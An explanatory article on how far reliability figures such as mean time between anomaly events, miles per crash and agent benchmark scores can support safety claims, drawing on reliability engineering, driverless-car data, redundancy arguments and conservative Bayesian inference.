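# Do stated safety metrics such as mean time between anomaly events reflect real safety?

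## What does "mean time between anomaly events" measure in a learned system?

Mean time between anomaly events measures a system's dependability as the average amount of operation between one recorded anomaly and the next. Developers and operators quote it, or something like it, for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A driverless-car company may report miles per crash, and an AI assistant company may report flagged sessions per million. Each figure divides an amount of use by a count of events, or the reverse.

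Suppose a system runs for 1,000,000 hours and its operator records 3 anomalies. The operator then reports a mean time between anomaly events of about 333,000 hours, or 38 years of continuous operation.

"Mean time between anomaly events" has no standard definition. It adapts mean time between failures, a measure from reliability engineering (the study of how often equipment breaks down), replacing "failure" with a looser term. An anomaly event is anything a stated rule counts as a departure from acceptable behaviour, whether or not it causes harm. A failure is behaviour that violates the system's stated requirement, whether or not anyone notices it. A count of anomaly events can therefore include events that are not failures and omit failures that were never recorded as anomalies.

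### What goes into the 333,000 hours

The count of 3 depends first on the rule for what counts as an event. The operator of a driverless car could count collisions, emergency stops, or every time the car passes within a metre of a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use the one-metre buffer to illustrate a safety performance indicator. The claim that the car keeps its distance is a lesser one, but it supports the critical claim that the car will not hit people, so repeated violations of the buffer are a warning about the critical claim. An operator who counts these violations will report a far shorter mean time than one who counts collisions, for the same car on the same roads.

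The count also depends on detection, because an event can enter the record only after a safety driver, a user who complains or an automatic check detects it.

The metric also depends on exposure, the amount of operation over which the operator counts events. A million hours could be one machine running for 114 years or a thousand copies running for six weeks, and it may include hours in which the system sat idle. Hours may also be the wrong unit for software. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) suggests counting calls to the algorithm instead. Whatever the unit, you can't compare event counts without knowing the exposure. California, for example, requires companies that test driverless cars to report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed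 these reports for December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had more disengagements than Zoox, 224 against 58, but it drove so much further that its rate was lower, at 0.083 per thousand miles against 0.593.

Mean time between anomaly events depends on operating conditions, which readers easily forget. Engineers call the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use its operational profile. Suppose that the example system worked at night for only 50,000 of its million hours, and that all 3 anomalies happened then. A customer who runs it at night half the time should expect an anomaly about every 33,000 hours, ten times as often as the stated figure suggests. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a US National Research Council study of how the Department of Defense tests its equipment, states that no system has a single true mean time between failures, because reliability varies with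 the conditions, stresses and usage it encounters.

### Rates, means and probabilities

Four classical measures recur below. In the table, the 3 anomalies count as failures for now, *k* is the number of failures, and *T* is the exposure.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, λ: expected failures per unit of exposure | estimated as *k* / *T* | 0.000003 per hour |
| Mean time between failures | *T* / *k*, which estimates 1 / λ when the rate is constant | 333,333 hours |
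| Probability of failure per hour: the chance of at least one failure in an hour | 1 − e^(−λ) when the rate is constant; almost exactly λ when λ is small | 0.000003 |
| Probability of failure on demand: the chance of failing on one occasion when the system has to act | failed demands / all demands | 0.00000015, if the system handled 20 requests an hour |

A failure rate per hour suits a system that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls. Aviation rules require catastrophic failure conditions to be so unlikely that none should occur in the operating life of an aircraft type, which Bloomfield and Rushby translate into about one per billion hours. Probability of failure on demand suits a system that acts only when needed. The National Research Council gives rockets and missiles as examples. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is another, since a year in which it was never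 needed is no evidence that it will work when it is. Probability of failure on demand also suits an image classifier or a chatbot, with each request counted as a demand.

Some systems need both measures. In the council's example, a cruise missile has a failure rate in flight and separate probabilities of failing at launch and at detonation. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools. It resembles the missile because it may work for hours and then issue a single command that nobody can undo.

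Treating *T* / *k* as an estimate of 1 / λ assumes a constant failure rate, meaning that every hour of operation is equally risky and one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The probability of running for *t* hours without a failure is then R(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*). On that assumption, one copy of the example system running all year has a 2.6% chance of at least one anomaly, and a fleet of a thousand copies should produce about 26 anomalies a year. Only 37% of copies would reach the mean of 333,000 hours, or 38 years, without an anomaly. When the risk changes with age, engineers use the hazard function h(*t*) = f(*t*) / R(*t*), where f(*t*) is the probability density of the time to failure. It gives the failure rate at age *t* among systems that have survived until then.

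Assessors usually assume a constant rate because it makes the statistics simple. The National Research Council lists other assumptions that come with it: each repair leaves the system as good as new, every copy follows the same distribution, and the environment stays the same. In its engineering statistics handbook, NIST, the US standards agency, offers a partial remedy by approximating a changing rate with a separate constant rate for each week or month.

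Real records often violate the assumption of a constant rate. Under a Poisson model, which describes event counts when the rate is constant, the variance of a count equals its mean. Pan and colleagues adjusted the California disengagement data for mileage and a steady trend, and still found about twice that variance for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling when they used the Poisson model's margins of error, but when they widened the margins to match the actual scatter, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. In such cases, they recommend continuing to monitor the rate rather than announcing progress.

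### Reliability and safety

All four measures concern reliability, which is how often a system departs from its requirement, whereas safety concerns harm. In the standard vocabulary, as Bloomfield and Rushby set it out, a fault is a cause, such as a design mistake; an error is the incorrect internal state that results; and a failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. A system may correct an error before it becomes a failure, and a failure may be safe or unsafe. A faulty train that stops has failed safely, but it adds one event to the count, just as a faulty train that crashes does.

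The textbook chapter *Safety* borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to show that a system can become more reliable without becoming safer. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, so its mean time between failures rises. But if the tank does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and explode more violently. A relief valve on a thinner tank protects the people nearby better. Accidents can also happen without any component failing, when parts that each work as specified interact in unforeseen ways. Bloomfield and Rushby list Three Mile Island among the disasters that arose from such interactions, sometimes in combination with a component fault.

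Engineers commonly express risk as the frequency of a harm multiplied by its severity. A mean time between events reflects only the frequency, and only of the events its counting rule includes.

### Why "failure" is harder to define for a learned system

An engineer can check a conventional component's behaviour against a written specification, but nobody can write down in full what makes an image a picture of a car. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the data as the specification of a learned component. That specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. When the data don't cover an input, somebody has to decide afterwards whether the output was a failure, and two reasonable people may disagree.

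A wrong output is not necessarily hazardous. If a vision system labels a parked van as a lorry, the car will probably still steer around it. A correct output can also count as a failure. Pan and colleagues score it that way if the system reached it by invalid reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. An operator who scores only final answers would record the opposite in both cases. Their rule is defensible for an agent whose reasoning triggers actions, but it requires a judge who can tell sound reasoning from unsound, and they concede that the model may have composed a fluent explanation after reaching its answer.

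Errors also cluster in rare cases. The National Academies explain that learning methods tend to achieve a low average error by doing better on common cases and worse on rare ones. If a medical imaging system is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that serves veterans or a rural population, cases that used to be rare may become common and raise the error rate. The average from the first hospital is then a poor forecast for the second.

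Unlike a pump, which is restored to its old condition, a learned system is usually repaired by replacing it with a new version. Pan and colleagues treat retraining or a change of policy as a repair whose effect the operator has to check, and they say that earlier evidence may no longer be valid when the model, its data sources or its tools change. If the operator in the example replaced the model twice during the million hours, 333,000 hours is an average over three systems, two of which are no longer in use.

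### Proposals to carry the classical measures over

Several authors have still proposed classical reliability measures for AI. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends using mean time between failures to warn of trouble early and to help regulators. It counts any underperformance against the intended function as a failure. The post also says that the proposal works only if someone has defined the incidents and data on them are available.

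Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, tried the idea on public data. They took the incidents that OpenAI listed on its service status page between 1 May and 21 October 2024 and sorted them by subsystem. Under "code and software" they found 17 incidents for ChatGPT in about 173 days, and so a mean time between failures of 10 days. (Their table prints the failure rate as 9.8 per day, evidently a percentage, since 17 incidents in 173 days is 0.098 per day.)

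The mean depends heavily on what counts as an event. Mishra and colleagues define failure as any deviation from expected performance, including incorrect outputs, but their incidents come from a status page, which lists service problems. Seven of the 17 incidents were surges in demand, and another was an excess of captchas. A chatbot that gave false answers all summer without an outage would have recorded no failures. The mean also depends on how incidents are sorted. The same tally lists nine more ChatGPT incidents under "computing", and adding them would cut the mean to less than seven days. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is subjective and short of data. The figure is a reasonable measure of service interruptions, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT was wrong.

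The standard definition of reliability, quoted in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025), refers to required functions, stated conditions and a specified period. Pan and colleagues similarly accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the configuration actually in use. They think collections of AI incident reports help to classify causes but cannot yield failure rates, because nobody recorded how much the systems were used. They know of no field repository that records agent failures together with hours or tool calls. Until one exists, outsiders have little basis for calculating a mean time between failures for agents in general.

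### Measures for AI agents

Research on agents has meanwhile focused on what happens when an agent attempts the same task again, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 90 out of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 10, while a second agent has a 90% chance of success at every task on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 90%.

Suppose two agents both average 90% success, but one always solves the same 90% of tasks while the other has a 90% chance of solving any task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish such agents by outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at the task. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.64. Another common measure is pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts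 succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats this share of tasks solved on every run as the direct measure of reliability, and the plain average as a measure of capability. Over five attempts, the steady agent stays at 90%, while the erratic one drops to 0.9⁵, or 59%, if attempts are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often aren't. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) pairs pass^k with the more lenient pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A developer could therefore correctly report the erratic agent's success rate as 59%, 90% or nearly 100%, depending on the measure.

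An operator can learn which 10 tasks the steady agent fails and avoid giving it those tasks, but can't prevent the erratic agent's failures this way.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They computed twelve measures in four categories: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little. The newer models broke fewer rules and their stated confidence matched their results more closely, but their consistency from run to run remained low.

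Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done in 1% of runs by an agent that behaves well in the other 99%. They calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rejects composite scores altogether and calls for minimum results to be set before the test runs begin. Both choices are sound, but neither turns a benchmark result into a failure rate in service, because benchmark designers pick the tasks and the mix may be very different from an operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues also relied on a language model to decide which runs contained violations, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

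### Recorded events and real failures

No person watches a million hours of operation, so the record depends on a monitor, meaning any automatic check, classifier or AI judge that determines whether an event is recorded. Testing a monitor requires ground truth, which is an independent verdict on each case, for instance from an engineer who reads the complete log. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether an event occurred and whether the monitor recorded one.

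| | Ground truth: failure | Ground truth: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor flags it** | *a*: detected failure | *b*: false alarm |
| **Monitor does not flag it** | *c*: missed failure | *d*: correctly left alone |

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, *a* / (*a* + *c*). Specificity is the share of acceptable cases that it does not flag, *d* / (*b* + *d*). If the operator records every flag, the count is *a* + *b*, whereas the number of failures is *a* + *c*. The two are equal only if there are as many false alarms (*b*) as missed failures (*c*).

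If the monitor checks the system once an hour, even a specificity of 99.9% would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million hours. So a count of only 3 means that either the monitor flags almost nothing or someone discarded most of its alarms. Either way, the count could be missing real failures.

The operator's 333,000 hours can therefore mislead in three ways. Three events are very little evidence, and a system several times better or worse could have produced the same count by chance. The monitor may have missed failures, in which case the true mean time between failures is shorter by an amount that can't be calculated from the log alone. The counting rule may also have little to do with harm, so an operator can lengthen the mean by rewriting the rule without making anyone safer.

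## How much failure-free operation does a low failure rate require?

Even if the operator notices every failure, the record can support only limited conclusions, because a system with a fairly high failure rate may, by chance, run for a long time without failing.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a system that acts on demand fails with the same probability *p* on every demand, whatever happened on earlier ones (a Bernoulli process). The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3.0. If *p* were above 3/*n*, a record of *n* demands without failure would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. An assessor who sees such a record can therefore state with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the bound is ln 100/*n*, or about 4.6/*n*.

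The Poisson model gives the same multiples for a system that works continuously. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), so *T* failure-free hours support the claim that λ is below 3/*T* at 95% confidence and below 4.6/*T* at 99%.

The 95% means that an assessor who follows the rule will wrongly pass fewer than 5 in every 100 systems that miss their target. It is not the probability that a particular system meets its target, which also depends on what the assessor knew about the system before the test.

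*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the hours that these formulas require. The last column below converts the 95% figure into years of one copy running continuously.

| Failure rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Years for one copy, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
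| below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| below 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |

### Three anomalies in a million hours

The Poisson model also applies when there have been anomalies, as with the operator that had 3 in 1,000,000 hours. If the true rate were 8.77 anomalies per million hours, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 3 or fewer. If it were 0.62, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 3 or more. Dividing a million hours by each rate gives a 95% interval for the mean time of about 114,000 to 1.6 million hours. This interval contains the stated figure of 333,000 hours, but its upper end is 14 times its lower end.

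An operator with no anomalies in the million hours could have claimed a mean time of at least 333,000 hours at 95% confidence. With 3 anomalies, the operator would need about 2.6 million hours to make the same claim.

Small counts also make it hard to tell whether a system has improved. Suppose the operator records 3 anomalies in one million hours and 1 in the next million, then announces that the mean time between anomalies has tripled. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, the later period would contain 1 or none of the 4 anomalies 5 times out of 16.

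### Tests and hours

Whether millions of trials are practical depends on whether the failure rate is measured per test or per hour. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from the UK's defence research laboratory, Ashmore (2014) calculates that demonstrating a one-in-a-million failure probability with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million successful tests. An automatic test rig for a control algorithm already in service ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so one core could complete them in about four hours. If the claim is instead about failures per hour of real-time operation, the same demonstration takes 4.61 million hours, or 526 years, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

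The rig needed an oracle, a program that decides whether each output is correct. Ashmore's oracle was a formal specification that a computer could run. A chatbot has no such specification, so a developer who asks one millions of questions in an afternoon still needs people or another model to mark the answers.

### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) is the best-known account of how far testing falls short. They worked at NASA and were concerned with software that flies aircraft. Their main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, which is ten times stricter than the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

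In a life test, engineers run *n* copies of a system, replace any that fail, and stop after *r* failures. The expected duration is the mean time to failure multiplied by *r*/*n*. If the mean time to failure is 1.14 million years, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000. The aviation target requires a mean time to failure one-tenth as long, so the expected wait is 114,000 years with one copy, or 11 years with 10,000.

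A test that stops at the first failure is too unreliable. If the engineers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a system that meets the 10-billion-hour target, they have a better than even chance of passing one that fails ten times as often. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but the test then takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because each copy was an expensive fault-tolerant computer. Copies of an AI model are cheap by comparison. A million of them would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months, which is enough in theory to support the aviation target at 95% confidence.

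*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) explains why failure-free hours added up across many copies of a program are weaker evidence than they seem. A million copies that run for an hour each provide no evidence about the second hour. The paper gives the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. A million copies started on the same date would pass 3 billion failure-free hours that summer, and all of them would fail on that same day in 2020.

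### Fixing bugs along the way

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, and its later versions fail less often. A reliability growth model uses this trend to estimate the failure rate of the latest version without testing that version from scratch. Butler and Finelli asked how much testing this would save.

They took data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to lower probabilities. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour target allows fewer than 3 failures in 10^15 inputs, and according to the fitted line, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it. The 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10^14 inputs, so testers running the program at operating speed would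 wait about 340,000 years for it to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The saving over plain testing is far too small. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that a line through six points continues for another eleven orders of magnitude. For a learned system, it is doubtful that bugs are removed one at a time, because retraining to fix a failure can change behaviour on unrelated inputs.

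Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and is repaired after each failure. Neither has a known defect at the end, but only the first program's record justifies confidence in its next 10,000 hours. Their claim that the mathematics requires a record with no failures is too strong, because a record with failures can still bound the failure rate, as the interval for the 3 anomalies shows. The problem with the second record is the repairs, because the hours before a repair were run on a different program.

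### Multiplying the rates of redundant versions

Redundancy might reduce the testing needed to show a low failure rate. Separate teams can write three versions of a program from the same specification, with the output decided by majority vote. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version has a one-in-a-million chance *p* of failing on an input, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3*p*², or 3 in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one system failure per 100 million hours. Engineers would only have to test each version enough to show that it fails on no more than one input in a million.

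Butler and Finelli calculate that without the assumption that versions fail independently, the same three versions could give a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. The system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together, so it can meet a one-in-a-billion target only if joint failures are at least that rare. Showing this directly takes as much testing as the redundancy was meant to avoid.

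A long test can also make dependent versions look independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing. If they then assumed independence, they would claim a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours, about 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli accept the assumption for physical breakdowns in hardware with separate housings and power supplies, but not for design mistakes. These come from human reasoning, and people who solve the same problem may go wrong on the same part of it.

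John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Participants wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements, and Knight and Leveson ran them on 1,000,000 inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, according to Butler and Finelli. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Other researchers' experiments confirmed the result, though critics disputed it. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that claims that multiple versions give ultra-high reliability remained unproven.

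Redundancy still helped. Les Hatton used the same data in 1997 to estimate that a majority vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times more reliable on average than a single version. The gain would have been nearly 500-fold if the versions had failed independently at the average rate. Daniels and Tudor caution that Hatton's estimate is based on one experiment and the programming practice of its day.

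Experiments like these can reveal dependence between program failures but can't rule it out at very low failure rates. Researchers need programs that fail fairly often to observe joint failures, so applying the results to highly reliable programs requires extrapolation.

### What remains when testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. Besides testing, reliability growth and redundancy, they considered the argument that a system is dependable because its developers followed good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence can support only a modest claim. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but often one that is still several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Even if developers built a system that fails once in a billion hours, nobody would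 know until it had been in service for a very long time. Society could refuse to deploy such systems, deploy them with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first.

Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought the argument still held. Requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million, while that of the EPR, a newer type of reactor then proposed for Britain, needed 1 in a billion. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but it was now doubtful whether the simulator and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct, could be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their 1993 paper, that no one can ever demonstrate a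 failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence its developers can collect.

In 2011 they would have put more weight on confidence, because an argument for a very low rate may itself be wrong. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger who knows only that a model is new faces a risk of up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the certification was wrong, so lowering the certified figure further would hardly help.

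Daniels and Tudor object that aviation has managed well without quantified software failure rates. They report that in nearly 30 years, investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the industry's main standard but failed to implement the requirements set for it. (Tudor's company, D-RisQ, develops a tool for proving software correct, the approach they favour.) This impressive record is the long operational experience that Littlewood and Strigini said would be needed, but it became available only after the aircraft had flown.

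A failure rate also depends on how narrowly failure is defined. Daniels and Tudor explain that in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software correctly implemented its requirements, which specified full nose-down trim after a sensor failed. A count of software failures would therefore exclude both crashes.

### When operating history counts as evidence

Ladkin and Littlewood accept the statistical approach but set three conditions for using it on software that has already been in use. The software's operation must be a Bernoulli or Poisson process. The operator must have detected every failure and recorded no false ones, a condition automatic monitors seldom meet. Past and planned use must satisfy the other assumptions of the mathematics, above all that future inputs will have exactly the same distribution as past ones.

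They explain the word "exactly" with the example of a maintenance mode. Some critical software has a mode in which technicians can inspect its internal data, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. In this mode, the software routinely fails to do its normal job. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history, which seems sensible. But if a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the customer's input distribution differs from the supplier's at a single point, and the software will fail there however many failure-free hours the supplier has logged.

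A program may depend on features of its surroundings that nobody has listed. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. It had no use for location data, and the programmers had deliberately avoided relying on it. But its failure-free record came from places where GPS worked, and when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

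The Bernoulli model also assumes that earlier runs don't affect later ones, which can be untrue of programs that retain data between runs. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run. The first 65,535 runs succeed, which by the 3/*n* rule supports a failure probability below 1 in 20,000, but the next run is certain to fail. They conclude that the Bernoulli model is unsuitable for most software. Ladkin and Littlewood would keep it for programs that return to a known starting state after each job, such as many reactor protection systems. Everything between one reset and the next then counts as a single demand.

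On that view, an AI agent could qualify, with each session counted as one demand, if it starts every session afresh, but not if it keeps notes between sessions or works on files it changed in an earlier one.

Ladkin and Littlewood apply their conditions to a client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. According to the table, that is more than enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10 million hours. But each run from start-up to shutdown has a long sequence of inputs that will almost certainly never recur. They infer that the past record is valid only if future runs have exactly the same sequences. That seems too strict, since a pollster can use a random sample to learn about voters outside it. But the client still has a problem, because an operating log is not a random sample of anybody's future use.

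Annex D of IEC 61508, the international functional safety standard for electronic systems, has a table of required failure-free hours. In *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2015) relays accounts of developers who showed assessors that they had "got the numbers" and asked for approval, even when the software had gone through many versions. In Daniels and Tudor's reproduction of the table from the 2010 edition, one entry requires fewer hours for 99% confidence than for 95%, which must be a misprint.

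The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has since rewritten the annex but has not yet published the new version. Voting on the third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027 (The 61508 Association, *Standards Development*). The contents list of IEC's February 2025 draft keeps the tables of failure-free operation and adds sections on examples of difficulties and the conditions for relying on operating history. Ladkin, who worked on the revision, was fairly happy with it, but in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) he reported near-universal agreement that the annex is not enough and much disagreement about what to add.

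### The same arithmetic for driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

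Stronger claims require many more miles of driving. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Demonstrating that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of the test succeeding if the claim is true, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the hundred cars.

These distances looked unrealistic in 2016, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before deployment by test driving alone. Robotaxi fleets have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, so the lowest of the three figures no longer looks unrealistic. But those miles span many software releases, and Daniels and Tudor hold that a reliability claim covers only the version tested, unless someone can justify applying evidence from earlier versions.

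*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposes building redundant sensing subsystems that rely on different sensors, such as cameras and radar, and validating each one separately. If two subsystems fail independently, showing that a dangerous sensing error happens less than once in a billion hours requires showing only that each subsystem fails less than once in about 31,600 hours, because the product of the two rates is one in a billion. By the zero-failure bound, that takes about 95,000 failure-free hours per subsystem, instead of 3 billion for the whole system.

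Butler and Finelli warned about this multiplication. Mobileye has a better case for it than the teams who wrote programs from a shared specification, because a camera and a radar respond to different physical signals. Its proposal also allows some dependence, as long as joint failures are at most a fixed multiple *c* as frequent as they would be if the failures were independent.

The value of *c* is hard to determine. Suppose each subsystem fails once in 31,600 hours, but only in the 1% of hours with some difficult combination of weather and traffic. During those hours, each fails about once in 316. Even if their failures are independent within the difficult hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 million hours overall, which is 100 times the target rate. Engineers who tested the subsystems separately would not detect this. If they recorded both together for 95,000 hours and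 saw no joint failure, they could conclude only that joint failures happen less often than once in 31,600 hours. They would need the full 3 billion hours to rule out a rate worse than the target by observation alone.

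## Can earlier evidence about a system reduce the testing needed?

The bounds so far are based only on the test record. But an assessor usually knows other things before testing starts, such as how the developers designed and checked the system, how similar systems performed, and perhaps how an earlier version behaved. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test record. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the test results. The updated distribution is called the posterior.

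### Updating on 300 demands

Suppose an assessor believes that a system's probability of failure on demand is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and is 80% sure that it is 1 in 10,000. The system then handles 300 demands without failing. The chance of this is 97% if the failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and 4.9% if it is 1 in 100. Multiplying each chance by its prior probability gives 0.8 × 0.970 = 0.776 and 0.2 × 0.049 = 0.0098. The posterior probability that the value is 1 in 10,000 is therefore 0.776 / (0.776 + 0.0098), or about 98.8%.

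This is a probability about one particular system, unlike classical 95% confidence, but it depends on the prior. An assessor who began only 10% sure of the better value would be 69% sure after the same 300 demands.

A system's true probability of failure could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a complete prior has to assign a probability to every range of values in that interval. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that assessors seldom have enough evidence to do this. Many instead choose a mathematically convenient distribution, which adds assumptions that nobody has justified. Plentiful failure data would outweigh those assumptions, but safety-critical systems produce few failures or none.

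Suppose the system in the example must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The assessor can defend being 80% sure that it fails once in 10,000 demands, but has no evidence about which failure rates should get the other 20% of the probability. If all of that 20% goes to a rate of 1 in 100, the 300 demands give 98.8% confidence that the system meets the requirement, but if it goes to a rate just above 1 in 1,000, they give only 84%.

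### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, removes this arbitrary choice of prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, considers every prior that is consistent with them, and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of these priors gives.

In the simplest case, the assessor is θ sure that the failure probability is at most ε, the developers' target, and wants to show that it is at most *b*, a less strict requirement. To find the least favourable prior, imagine an opponent who may place the probability anywhere that the stated belief allows. The opponent wants a clean record to be weak evidence. A good system should therefore be as likely as possible to fail during the test, so the opponent puts all of θ at ε, the worst value that still counts as good. A bad system should be as likely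 as possible to pass, so the remaining 1 − θ goes just above *b*. After *n* demands without failure, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is then

θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

With θ = 80%, ε = 1 in 10,000 and *b* = 1 in 1,000, the confidence reaches 95% after about 1,730 demands, compared with about 3,000 under the classical rule. An assessor who starts 90% sure needs about 830 demands, and one who starts 10% sure needs about 5,700. Anyone who starts less than about 56% sure needs more testing than the classical rule requires.

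No amount of failure-free testing can justify a bound below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below ε the failure probability might be.

The least favourable prior also depends on the question. If the assessor wants the chance of failure on the next demand, this prior puts the doubtful probability at the value that makes that chance highest, rather than just above *b*. Zhao and colleagues show that using the least favourable prior for one question to answer the other can give a dangerously optimistic result. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) answer the next-demand question for an assessor who is 80% confident that a system has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident per demand. The system needs about 1,000 accident-free demands before the assessor can put the risk of an accident on the next demand at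 no more than 1 in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed figure.

### Confidence that software has no faults

Engineers can gather evidence about the software itself, rather than its failure rate, by proving parts of a program correct, reviewing its code or tracing each line to a requirement. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, a 2013 paper by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, observes that assessors rarely combine such evidence with failure probabilities.

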